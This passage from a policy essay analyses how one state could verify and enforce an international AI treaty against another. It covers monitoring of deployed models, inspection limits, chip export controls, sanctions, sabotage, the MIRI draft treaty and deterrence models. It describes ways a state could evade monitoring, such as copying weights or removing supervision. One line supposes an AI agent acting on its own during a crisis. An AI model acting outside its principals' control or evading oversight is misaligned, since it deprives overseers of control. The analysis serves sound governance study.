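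The drafters know about this problem, which is one reason the draft also bans research into better training methods. The treaty's technical body could also lower the chip limit, perhaps to eight. But a lower limit would mean searching for smaller clusters, and the drafters already expect those below 100 chips to be difficult to find. B could also link many small clusters over the internet. Sixty-three clusters of 16 chips would have slightly more raw power than the 1,000-chip site, though slow connections would waste some of it. The draft forbids this too, but such small, scattered clusters would still be hard to find.

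### Why deployment is harder to check than training

The power experiments distinguish training from inference, but to enforce a limit on deployment, A has to distinguish permitted inference from forbidden inference. B's chips take in text, apply the weights and produce more text whether the model is helping a bank's customers or planning an experiment for the next generation of AI. A chip count would not reveal the difference, and a limit on data flow would let both uses through. None of the power experiments tested for this difference, and Wasil and colleagues left unauthorized deployment to future research.

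Someone would have to look at what goes into the model and what comes out. AI companies already do this to catch users who want help with biological weapons, though Scher and colleagues are unsure how thorough that monitoring is. An outside power would have to examine requests from B's banks, hospitals and perhaps ministries. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that the monitors would have to know about every copy of the model. It suggests using strong security to keep the weights in one data centre, and watching that data centre closely. Such security can work well against thieves, but it is less reassuring when the suspect is the government that controls the building and may have made a copy before the monitors arrived.

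The safeguards that A and B agreed on would also be hard to verify. An inspector could test the shut-off switch during a visit, but would learn little about whether anyone was watching the system at other times.

Deployment also leaves almost no breakout time. While B is training a forbidden model, A has weeks or months to notice and respond. Once the weights exist, B can copy them to another site and run them as soon as they have loaded. If the model already runs legally under supervision, B only has to remove the supervision. This is why Scher and colleagues want to stop training before dangerous systems exist, since governments would otherwise have to control inference as well. In August 2025, they thought it was not obvious that existing models could do much to bring superintelligence closer. Models have become much better at AI research since then, so a treaty that ignored inference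 would now miss more of the danger.

Scale does give A one advantage. One copy of a model doing research is probably a small threat, and running thousands of copies takes thousands of chips. Baker and colleagues concentrate on computing at that scale. If B had to account for all the time on its declared chips, and inspectors could rerun a random sample of the jobs, B would find it difficult to pass off a large research effort as banking. But B would have to hand over data from real jobs, and it has reasons to refuse even if it is keeping its promise.

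### Why an honest state might refuse inspectors

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this reluctance to explain why arms control is so rare. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) summarizes their argument and applies it to AI. A will accept a limit only if it can see enough to judge whether B is complying. B will accept inspection only if what A sees would not help A in a later crisis or war. Both conditions are easy to meet when satellites can show enough from outside. They conflict when the evidence is inside buildings also used for secret work, because a visit thorough enough to reassure A could also expose B's weaknesses. There may then be no level of access that both would accept, even if both would prefer a working agreement to a race.

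Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, identify two features of a technology that affect how bad this conflict is. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell forbidden uses from permitted ones. Integration is how deeply the technology is built into ordinary industry. Missile silos are easy to recognize and serve no civilian purpose, so outsiders can count them without learning much else. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may be full of trade secrets. These problems help explain why the treaty banning biological weapons still has no standing inspection system, although Daley says disputes over export controls and biodefence also contributed.

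Daley puts large AI clusters between the two. The buildings are conspicuous and the chips come from a small number of suppliers, which should help a treaty that limits training. But for a limit on deployment, B's data centre is much more like the fermenter, because its forbidden and permitted work look alike and use the same chips.

An inspector who came to check a training run could also learn how quickly B can mobilize its computing power, where the bottlenecks are, which sites do military work and how its best laboratory operates. Daley argues that AI makes this worse because better analysis can extract more from records that seemed harmless. B must consider what A might infer from them five years later, so it has reason to share less. A is then less certain that B is complying and asks for more access, which makes B more afraid of spying.

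The United States and the Soviet Union failed to settle such a dispute when they were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests in early 1963. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to visit suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three inspections a year, and Washington asked for seven. According to Daley, both numbers reflected how much doubt each government would accept, not a technical calculation, and the Soviets also had to consider the risk of spying. The two governments disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language too, and they never agreed on a complete ban. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the only kind that required inspectors.

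Opponents of a complete ban on nuclear tests could also point to real technical doubts. A state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, but nobody knew how practical this was. Daley expects opponents of an AI treaty to use hypothetical cheating in the same way. They could cite a cluster of 16 chips in a basement, which would be very hard to rule out.

The best reply to Coe and Vaynman is that inspectors no longer have to walk around a building to verify compliance. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both states would build and guard together. B's machines would produce hashes of their work, B would send the underlying data to the neutral site in encrypted form, and software that both sides had examined would check it there. A would receive only the verdict. If this worked, A could learn whether B had broken the rules without learning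 how B's best laboratory trains its models. The MIRI draft makes a cruder concession by allowing more automated monitoring and fewer visits from foreigners at sensitive sites.

No one has shown that such a system would withstand a hostile state. Harack and colleagues say that the cost, difficulty and timetable of the version that uses network hardware are uncertain, and there is still no realistic plan for the neutral data centre. Daley cites research that reduced leaks in six narrowly defined verification tasks, but he calls it conjecture that the same method can work for a whole treaty. The method also cannot stop A from combining the verdicts with what it already learns from its spies and satellites.

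Rivals could start testing these verification systems together before they agree on any limits, as seismologists did for nuclear tests. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and trying out much of the verification system that later became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks an AI version would have to move much faster, through short rounds of testing that could begin unofficially.

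## What can an outside power do after finding a breach?

Most of A's options would punish B without switching the system off. Complaints, trade limits and sanctions work only if B decides the system is not worth the trouble. Sabotage, seizure and military attack could stop it against B's will, but each could start a war. The table lists the options from mildest to most severe and assumes the system runs on chips that B's own company owns.

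| Response | Effect on the running system | Speed | Cost to A | Likely retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private complaint | B may quietly switch it off | Days | Low, but it warns B | None |
| Public accusation | None directly | Days to months | May expose intelligence sources | Denial and counter-accusation |
| Suspending A's own obligations | None | Immediate | Less safety or less information | B suspends its obligations too |
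| Loss of market or cloud access | Stops only the parts on foreign servers | Minutes for servers, weeks for markets | Lost business | Bans on A's companies |
| Export controls | None at first | Months to years | Lost chip sales | Limits on minerals |
| Financial sanctions | None directly | Weeks to years | Disrupted trade and banking | Sanctions on A's companies |
| Cyber sabotage | May stop it, perhaps briefly | Minutes, after long preparation | Loses secret access to B's networks | Attacks on A's networks |
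| Seizure | Stops the chips that A takes | Days at sea; needs troops on land | Risk of combat | Seizures or military action |
| Military attack | Destroys chips but not distant copies | Hours to days | Possible war | Up to nuclear war |

### Complaints and suspended promises

A private complaint lets B back down without embarrassment. It is most likely to work when the company removed the safeguards on its own, because B's ministry could order the company to restore them the same day. The incident line that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026 could carry the complaint. But if B's government is behind the breach, a complaint gives it time to copy the weights to another site and alter the logs.

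A public accusation puts more pressure on B but also makes it harder for B to back down, since shutting the system down would look like a confession. A also has to publish some evidence, and every detail helps B work out who or what revealed the breach. A may have to accept both drawbacks if it wants other governments to help, because few could explain to their own companies why they were giving up trade with B if the reason was secret.

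International law generally lets a state suspend all or part of a two-party treaty after the other side seriously breaches it. A could keep people watching its own AI systems, which protects A as well, and stop admitting B's inspectors. B would then probably expel A's inspectors, and A would know even less about what B was running.

### Foreign operators and cloud services

If B's company sells its AI abroad, A can ban the product within weeks, but the company in the example mostly serves banks and hospitals at home, so it would lose little. Cutting off its access to foreign servers could do more, because a cloud provider can close an account in minutes, stopping anything the company runs there.

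A's reach depends on who runs the servers as well as where they are. International law recognises a state's authority over its own companies even when they act abroad, so a government can give orders to a domestic company that runs a data centre in another country. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) estimates this leverage using public reports on 775 existing and planned data centre projects, together worth about $360 billion, in 123 countries outside the United States. The study recorded who operated each project.

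American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these accounted for 48% of the investment, which the researchers used as a stand-in for computing capacity. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share of investment was 56%. About 54% of the world's computing capacity is inside the United States. If American companies operate 48% of the remaining 46%, Washington might be able to claim authority over about 76% of the total.

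That figure is rough. The data end in 2024, the researchers could not identify an operator for 36% of the investment, and public information on China is scarce. Leverage also varies by region. American operators are common in the Americas and Europe, but India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa have large projects with no identifiable American or Chinese operator. Inside China, American cloud companies work through Chinese partners, so an order from Washington would probably achieve little there. China would have even less leverage if the United States broke an agreement, since Chinese companies operated only about 1% of the recorded investment outside China.

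Even where an American company runs the building, the host government controls the police and could take over the site or forbid the company to obey Washington. Richardson and colleagues expect that the United States would usually have to negotiate such claims with the host. Operators therefore offer the most leverage in countries friendly to the United States or that would rather not take sides, and the least in a rival state like B.

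### How chip controls work

An export control forbids sending certain goods abroad, or passing them between foreign buyers, without a government licence. AI chips suit this kind of rule because few companies can make them. The American companies Nvidia and AMD design most of the advanced AI chips on the open market, but they rely on other companies' factories, mainly TSMC's in Taiwan. The factories need lithography machines, which use light to print circuits onto silicon, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked beside the processor and feeds it data at the speed it needs. Most of this memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

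A country that loses access to any of these stages has to develop its own replacement, which can take many years. The United States needs its allies' help because most of the factories are outside its borders. It also claims authority over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, even after a foreign company has built them into a server.

The first broad U.S. limits on exports of chips and chipmaking machines to China date from October 2022. A year later the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security extended them to more chips and machines, apparently to match Japanese and Dutch rules, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). In December 2024 the bureau added some types of high-bandwidth memory.

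The Trump administration then loosened the controls. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security made this official in January with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), under which officials review applications to sell certain chips to China case by case instead of presuming refusal. The conditions in the Federal Register limit shipments of a product to China to half of what American customers receive. The US government approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026). A university with close ties to the Chinese army bought H200s in October, although it was on an American blacklist.

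On 16 November 2026 the bureau turned to rented computing. Chinese companies had been using Nvidia chips in other countries over the internet, above all in Malaysia, without breaking any rule. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a Chinese-owned company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H100 counts for 15,840 units, so the limit is about 750 H100s.

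The rule also covers chips already in data centres abroad, which is unusual for an export rule. An operator that was already renting out more than the limit has 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule separately requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk of smuggling. It exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest videos or products. Chinese companies can still rent capacity in data centres inside the United States, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026).

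With 750 H100s, a company could reach the MIRI draft treaty's training ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about 39 days. By training for longer, it could produce a model that the treaty would forbid while staying within the American limit of 750 chips.

### What chip controls can slow

Chip controls limit what B can add but have no direct effect on chips already installed there. The available forecasts suggest that they limit even the additions only partly. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expects China to have computing power equal to 1.7 million H100s by the end of 2026, according to *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026), an article on a German investors' site. China was on course to add another 1.3 million in 2027, about half of it rented abroad. Tim Fist of the institute thinks the new rule could cut remote access roughly in half.

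If that applied only to new rentals, China would end 2027 with the equivalent of about 2.7 million H100s instead of 3 million. If it also applied to the capacity that Chinese companies already rent, the total would be closer to 2.5 million, which is still far more than China has now.

Suppose B has as much computing power as China and needs 10,000 H100s, less than 1% of its total, for the forbidden system. Even a perfect embargo would not stop B from running the system, because B could reassign chips from online shopping or video apps. Controls would do more against a plan to run a hundred times as many copies or to train a much larger successor.

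Evidence on what the chip export controls have achieved is mixed. In 2025, three years after the first broad limits, Scher and colleagues put the nearest Chinese company only about six months behind the leading American ones. The gap might have been smaller without the controls, but nobody can observe that. *Chip-Exportkontrollen* reports that several Chinese laboratories now take a year or more between releases instead of six months, which is consistent with a chip shortage. But Huawei has brought its next AI chip forward by nine months, so the controls may be speeding up the development of a Chinese chip industry that would make them useless.

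Enforcement is another weakness. Before the new rule, the Institute for Progress expected smuggled chips to supply 7% of China's advanced computing by the end of 2027. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December that he believes smuggling takes place. The historian Chris Miller, quoted in Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*, thinks the November rule will be "a pretty big shift" if enforcement is at least half-hearted. Even half-hearted enforcement is uncertain, because controls reduce the sales of influential American companies. Huang has long opposed strict limits on China, and Trump helped him get his job back a week after the rule came out.

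The rule may also use up leverage that an enforcer would want later. Remote access supplied about 24% of China's AI computing, according to Mint. In a crisis, the United States could have ordered operators to cut off that access, but it has no such power over an H200 in Shanghai. Once Chinese companies have moved to domestic chips, the United States can no longer make that threat. Brian Wong, of the University of Hong Kong, told The Business Times that China's priority is to end its dependence on the United States within two to three years.

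### China's counter-threat

China has shown that it can also cut off supplies. In December 2024, it retaliated against the Biden administration's wider chip controls by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in semiconductors and military equipment. In April 2025, after Trump announced new tariffs, it put controls on seven rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets and other products. It greatly widened those controls in October.

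American buyers could not easily switch suppliers, because China produces about 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, according to US government estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). The article credits the Chinese controls with helping to make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war.

Trump and Xi reached a truce in South Korea at the end of October 2025, and the next month China suspended the ban and its wider rare-earth controls. In September, the United States had closed a loophole in its blacklist by extending it to any company at least half owned by blacklisted ones. Swanson (2025), in *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*, reported that the United States suspended this rule for a year after the trade talks. It had used as a trade concession a rule that the Commerce Department had justified on security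 grounds.

The Business Times describes a tacit bargain that followed, in which the United States would hold off on new technology restrictions and China would keep exporting the minerals. The November 2026 chip rule tested that bargain. China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* (2026), but a week later it extended the suspension of the minerals ban until 27 January 2027. The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported that China had already extended the pause on rare-earth controls to 10 January.

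The United States tightened its chip controls, and China did not cut off the minerals, at least in the first weeks. But both pauses now last only about two months, and China can restore the restrictions by letting the pauses lapse. China's general licensing rules and its ban on sales to the American military also remain in force, as Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund pointed out in Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

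The timing of such an exchange favors B. A chip embargo might take years to hold back B's AI projects, while a factory in A that needs B's minerals stops when its stocks run out. The factory's owner may have nothing to do with AI and would probably ask A's government to settle. A could prepare by stockpiling minerals and paying for mines elsewhere, but it would have to start long before it found a breach.

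### Financial sanctions and force

Financial sanctions freeze a company's foreign assets and bar banks and investors from dealing with it. They hurt most when a company needs foreign money or suppliers. B's company pays its engineers and its electricity bill in B's currency, and B's government could lend it whatever it needed. The Chinese surveillance companies that the United States blacklisted in 2019 survived with similar help from their home market. Sanctions on B's largest banks would hurt B much more, but they would also hurt A's exporters and lenders, and B could seize the property of A's companies in return.

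Cyber sabotage is the first option that could stop the system without B's agreement. A's hackers could wipe the servers, corrupt the weights or shut down the cooling so that the chips overheat. The attack itself takes minutes, but finding a way into a well-guarded network can take months. B could load a clean copy of the weights on other machines, perhaps within a day, and would then look for the security flaw A used. If the attack also disrupted banks and hospitals that use the same servers, B might not accept that it was aimed at one AI system. A's data centres would be an obvious target for retaliation.

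Seizure is practical only outside B. A's navy or a friendly customs service could stop a shipment of chips on its way to B, which would slow expansion as an export control would. A would have to send soldiers to take the chips from the provincial city. A missile strike would be quicker and destroy equipment that B might need months or years to replace. It would not destroy copies of the weights elsewhere, and it would probably kill people on the territory of a nuclear-armed state.

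### What the MIRI draft would allow

The MIRI draft puts most of these responses into one treaty. A government that suspects a breach first notifies the other side, which must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the drafters used as a model, allows ten days. Five days is fast for diplomats, but an illegal training run on 10,000 H100s could finish in three days.

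If the accuser is not satisfied with the explanation, it can request a challenge inspection. Once the treaty's Executive Council approves, the accused country has 24 hours to open the site, and officials may search vehicles that leave in the meantime. Both countries must accept the inspectors. No country has to allow more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

Under the draft, the council starts with two members, the United States and China, and needs consensus to approve an inspection, so either country can block an inspection of itself. The council also needs consensus to find a violation, make a country give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend force. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the members of its Executive Council vote to stop it, and the accused state has no vote.

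Scher and colleagues gave the two countries a veto because they do not think an agreement could work without both. After a veto, inspectors would still watch declared data centres, and the treaty's technical body would still have to give everything it learned to both governments, which would also run their own investigations. The council could be formidable against any other country, since the two strongest AI powers would be acting together.

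But the council can punish either of those two only if that state agrees, so each is left with what it can do alone. The draft's article on "Protective Actions" allows for this. These actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military attacks on AI hardware. Any party may take them without the council's permission if it has "credible evidence" that another state is trying to build or deploy superintelligence in violation of the treaty. The drafters base this on the right of self-defence, although lawyers disagree about how far that right extends before an attack.

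Under the draft's definitions, anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorization is presumed to be aiming for superintelligence, so the evidence does not have to show that superintelligence is close. B's system might count as a breach even without a new training run, because it does AI research, and the draft's ban on research into better training methods would probably cover some of that work.

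A Protective Action is supposed to be a last resort. Except in an emergency, a state must first try other measures, such as trade restrictions, asset freezes and an appeal to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China also have vetoes. It must publicly explain what it is attacking and what would make it stop, and it may not annex territory. It must spare civilians and essential services, but it has to do so only "wherever practical". The Executive Council reviews the action afterwards, but if the attacker is a member, it can block a finding against itself.

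The rest of the treaty would make such an attack easier. The drafters say that chips gathered in declared sites are "easier to surveil and disable if necessary". Gathering them strengthens the threat behind the agreement, but it also gives a government that fears attack a reason not to sign, or to keep some chips elsewhere.

The draft even has the parties promise not to treat a justified Protective Action as a provocation or retaliate against it. Scher and colleagues argue that stating the consequences plainly makes deterrence more effective. A small state that faced both great powers might accept the loss of a data centre. But if A bombed the one in the provincial city, B would have to decide within hours whether A's missiles were aimed only at the chips, and whether to keep its promise not to retaliate against the country that had just attacked it.

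## When is a threat to enforce believable?

A's threats will deter B only if B expects A to carry one out and expects to be worse off as a result. Fred Iklé pointed out in 1961 that deterring violations is a separate problem from detecting them. He warned, in a passage that Roberts quotes, that a nation will not be deterred if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". B could discourage a reaction by putting its missiles on alert, circumvent an embargo by buying chips through other countries, and absorb sanctions by lending its AI company money.

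### Restoring the balance and going beyond it

Restoring the balance, for instance by A building its own forbidden system after B does, barely deters cheating. Iklé summed up the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". B would lose the treaty's benefits, but a government that valued them highly would be unlikely to cheat.

A state may not want to restore the balance by matching a rival's violation. Roberts points out that the United States was not going to respond to a Russian breach of the biological weapons ban by rebuilding the arsenal it had given up in 1969. A government that fears unsupervised AI would be just as reluctant to run unsupervised AI of its own.

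Punishment that goes beyond restoration deters better. A would treat the breach as a sign of hostile intent, give up on negotiated restraint and arm so heavily that B might end up weaker than if it had never cheated. But the enforcer would have to make what Iklé called a "double sacrifice", paying for more weapons and accepting a more dangerous arms race. In AI, the faster race might itself cause the accident the treaty was meant to prevent. Iklé also doubted that economic and political sanctions would work without military measures behind them, and he expected injured governments to lose interest in punishment when it interfered with their other long-term policies.

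The record up to 2001 gave him some support. Roberts found few cases in which a violator had returned to compliance without a change of regime. But the American negotiator Robert Gallucci credited sanctions with helping to persuade North Korea's leaders to make the decisions Washington wanted during the nuclear crisis of the 1990s.

### Would B cheat?

Iklé's test was whether a violator fears consequences that outweigh its gains. In symbols, B is deterred if d × r × P > G, where d is the chance that A detects the breach, r is the chance that A responds to a breach it has detected, P is the penalty and G is B's gain from cheating.

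Suppose the penalty is five times B's gain from cheating, G. A detects 90% of breaches, and B thinks a detected breach has a 10% chance of drawing a response. The expected penalty is 0.9 × 0.1 × 5G, or 0.45G, which is less than the gain, so B is better off cheating. Perfect detection would raise the expected penalty only to 0.5G. If detection stays at 90% but the chance of a response rises to 30%, the expected penalty is 1.35G and B is better off complying. At that detection rate, B breaks even when the chance of a response is about 22%.

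These numbers are invented, but whenever detection is already good and a response is doubtful, A gains more by making a response more likely than by improving detection. Better monitoring can still make a response more likely by producing evidence that convinces A's allies.

Restoration cannot satisfy the inequality. If A can only cancel B's gain, the penalty P equals the gain G, so the expected penalty cannot exceed G even when detection and response are both certain.

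Deterrence depends on B's estimate of r, so A may be fully determined to act and still fail to deter B if B thinks A is bluffing. P can also shrink after the breach. If the forbidden system gives B a large economic or military lead, A will be less able to punish B a year later, so B has a reason to cheat quickly.

### Would A act?

B will estimate r partly by putting itself in A's place. A should act if the expected harm it would prevent is greater than its direct losses from acting plus q × W, where q is how much acting raises the chance of war and W is the loss a war would bring.

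Suppose A thinks B's system has a 10% chance of causing a loss of 100, in A's own units, and that an attack has a 50% chance of preventing it. The attack then averts an expected loss of 5. If carrying it out means a loss of 1 and a war would mean a loss of 200, A breaks even when the risk of war, q, is 2%. At any higher risk, A should leave the system alone. The table changes one part of the example at a time.

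| Case | Expected harm averted | Highest added chance of war worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 5 | 2% |
| A puts the chance of the loss at 50% | 25 | 12% |
| War would cost 1,000 | 5 | 0.4% |
| The attack only delays B, which cuts the chance of the loss from 10% to 8% | 2 | 0.5% |

Delay is probably the most realistic case, because B can keep a copy of the weights and buy more chips. A year's delay helps A if A uses the time to improve its defences or negotiate. But if the delay lowers the chance of the loss only to 9%, the benefit just covers the direct cost, and any added risk of war would make enforcement not worthwhile.

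All these figures are illustrative, and a real government could not measure most of them. Experts disagree even about how much A stands to lose. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most kinds of mental work at least as well as people. He doubts that AGI would let a country reliably destroy a rival's nuclear forces or block every missile fired in return. No one could rehearse such an attack realistically, and the defender could use decoys, disconnect its systems from outside networks or find other ways to deliver its weapons. If Fearon is right, B's lead would not leave A defenceless, so A has less to fear from waiting, and a war would still be disastrous for both.

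In the same collection, Karl Mueller replies in effect that governments act on what they believe. A could attack because it feared a disarming strike, even if such a strike was technically impossible. Mueller also notes that threats to retaliate against limited or deniable attacks are hard to make credible. This lowers q for secret sabotage, which makes it attractive to A. But a penalty that A will not admit to imposing does little to warn other governments against cheating.

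The same calculation applies to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal for rivals to deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr prefers mutual restraint and resilience to MAIM.

### Why other countries leave it to A

Suppose sanctions costing 10 would make B switch the system off, and ten countries would each gain 3 if it did. Together they would gain 30, but none would pay 10 alone. Even if they agreed to pay 1 each, every government would prefer to free-ride, keeping its money and letting the other nine make up the difference.

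Trade sanctions increase the temptation to leave enforcement to others. When most countries stop selling to B, those that continue can charge more. A country that joins the sanctions also gives B a reason to stop selling it minerals or to seize its companies' property. Roberts found that multilateral arms control depended heavily on a few strongly interested states to get the others to act. He worried that the United States, the one country generally able to do this, took only an occasional interest.

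A powerful state may still bear most of the burden of enforcement if it has more at stake than a single breach. Roberts argued that if Iraq and North Korea got away with their weapons programmes, other governments would conclude that the major powers could not make anyone comply. The harm that enforcement averts can therefore include later breaches elsewhere. But Roberts was writing about two fairly weak states. Making an example of a nuclear-armed rival is far more dangerous, and other countries have a better excuse for staying out.

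### A promise that B cannot make

War destroys things that both sides want, so two governments should usually be able to find a settlement that each prefers to fighting. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) explains why they may fail even when neither hides anything from the other. A state that is growing stronger can promise its rival generous terms, but once it is strong enough it will want terms that favor itself more. The rival foresees this and may attack while it still has the advantage.

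Suppose A and B are equally likely to win a war today, and that a war would destroy a fifth of whatever they are dividing. A can then expect 40% of the original total from fighting now, which is half of the 80% that would survive. Suppose also that B's AI will soon raise B's chance of winning to 80%. B could then expect 64% from a war and would accept no less in a settlement, leaving A with at most 36%. If A cares enough about the long run, it does better to fight now. Both would do better with a permanent split of 45% for A and 55% for B than with war now, but nothing would make B stick to that split later.

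In Powell's simplest version, patient states end up at war if the shift in the chance of winning, multiplied by the share that survives a war, is larger than the share that war destroys. When war destroys a fifth, a shift of more than 25 percentage points is enough. When war destroys half, no shift is enough, because it would have to exceed 100 points. So in this model A has no reason to start a war that is certain to go nuclear. War becomes possible again if A thinks a limited strike carries only a small chance of nuclear war, because the expected destruction is then much lower.

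How fast B gains strength also matters. If the change is slow, the two governments can keep adjusting their terms, but a sudden AI breakthrough could increase B's power by more than any concession B makes beforehand could offset.

B may have a similar fear about obeying A. If B gives up its most capable AI system, A may be able to demand more later. Powell also considers disputes over things that are themselves sources of power, such as the Golan Heights before the 1967 Six Day War. In the models Powell discusses, small concessions that shift power gradually need not lead to war, but a concession that shifts a lot of power at once can. A would therefore have a better chance of persuading B to restore human supervision than to delete the system, which would shift more power.

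In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro presents an argument he developed with Alexandre Debs that most large and rapid shifts in power come from a government's decision to invest in weapons. Rivals may threaten a preventive attack, which is meant to stop a future capability before any attack by the government that is arming is imminent. If rivals can see the investment clearly, this threat deters the government from investing and peace holds. If the investment may stay hidden, the government may try to finish a weapon before its rivals find out, and they may attack on suspicion alone. The more effective preventive attacks are, the more likely states are to launch them against a country that is not arming at all. Debs and Monteiro use the 2003 invasion of Iraq as their example.

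On this account, A has a better chance of deterring a huge training run, which it can probably see, than the use of a finished model in an ordinary data centre. The threat is also weaker if B expects an attack even when it keeps the agreement, because B then has less to lose by breaking it.

### Threatening a risk instead of a war

A cannot easily convince B that it would choose to fight a nuclear war over one data centre. The economist Thomas Schelling thought that a state in this position could still threaten to raise the risk of a war that neither side wanted. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling 1980, first published in 1960) compares this to two people in a boat. If one threatens to drown them both unless the other rows, the other will not believe him. But if he starts rocking the boat, the other has a reason to row, because the boat might tip over even though neither wants it to.

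Schelling calls the deliberate creation of such a risk "brinkmanship". The person making the threat must not fully control the danger, because otherwise the other side can assume he will stop in time.

Schelling also explains why A's position is harder once B has started running the system. A can deter B from starting while waiting for B to move first, but to make B stop, A has to act first and often has to keep up the pressure until B gives in. A could put forces on alert, send warships close to B's coast or break repeatedly into its military networks. Each action might do little damage, but any of them could start a chain of responses that escalated out of control.

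Schelling imagines imposing a 1% risk of disaster for each week that the opponent refuses to comply. After ten weeks, the total risk would be about 10%, and after a year about 41%. In the basic example, A could accept at most a 2% chance of war, so it would have to stop after two weeks. If B guessed this, it could hold out for a third week.

Scholars have long disputed whether such threats leave anything to chance. *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Pauly and McDermott, 2023) discusses Powell's objection that if both sides' nuclear forces can survive an attack and leaders stay in control, a rational leader will never take the final step, so limited attacks will remain limited.

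Pauly and McDermott agree that leaders usually still decide how to respond in a crisis, but they deny that this removes the risk of war. Leaders may overreact to an accident, lose control of their anger or fear, or misread something a subordinate did without permission. During the Cuban missile crisis, an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace by mistake, and Soviet forces shot down another over Cuba without Moscow's approval. Neither event started a war automatically, because John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev still had to decide how to respond.

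This makes A's threat more believable, but B cannot reliably estimate q from it. In an AI crisis, B might also be unable to tell whether A had ordered an intrusion or one of A's AI agents had acted on its own.

### What Root's game models add

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to model a race between the United States and China. It starts with a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by acting against the other, no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off if they cooperated. In this game, mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but the two governments end up sabotaging each other.

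Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, lets the players meet repeatedly, and allows pre-emptive strikes. Each added assumption makes the rivalry less stable. Cooperation to stop AI from spreading to other groups becomes possible only when he includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, loss of control over AI, or the spread itself.

Repetition helps cooperation in many games because a player can punish cheating in the next round. But that threat deters little if one player might win a permanent advantage first, which is a common fear about AGI.

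The sabotage result does not show that A would enforce a treaty, because in a single-round game neither side has seen what the other will do and so cannot be responding to a breach. Sabotage is A's best choice only if its expected benefit exceeds A's total expected loss, including q × W. It is no longer the best choice if B is likely enough to retaliate with serious force. The models also have only two players, so they cannot show whether other countries would help or free-ride.

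In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) give the two governments a different choice, between developing AGI at a normal pace and going faster with less attention to safety. Both have the same information and choose at the same time. If the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk of hurrying, they are more likely to race. If the risk is greater, they may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable. The main game assumes that exactly one country will develop AGI, so the game can help explain how two governments might agree to slow down, but it cannot be used to test a treaty that forbids the technology.

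*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes stronger assumptions and concludes, more bleakly, that the size of a global catastrophe has no effect on a state's decision to deploy AGI. Its model of an AGI race assumes that the winner dominates its rival so completely that the rival cannot retaliate, and that one state's waiting does not reduce the chance of catastrophe. In its model of a nuclear standoff, by contrast, the more destructive a war would be, the less willing each side is to strike first, because a state that waits can expect to survive.

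Fearon's argument about nuclear weapons casts doubt on the assumption of complete dominance. The assumption about waiting may be harder to dismiss. If B expects A to run the same dangerous system anyway, fear of the system gives B little reason to switch off its own. Root's path to cooperation requires each government to believe that its own restraint would make the world safer, which is difficult unless it expects the other to hold back too.

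## What happened when major powers broke arms control treaties?

When a major power has broken an arms control treaty, other governments have usually complained and negotiated for years, and have sometimes left the treaty. Nobody has bombed a permanent member of the UN Security Council to enforce an arms control treaty, and the Council has never imposed sanctions on a permanent member. But the Soviet Union once admitted a breach and undid it, which makes the record less bleak for A.

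### The route through the Security Council

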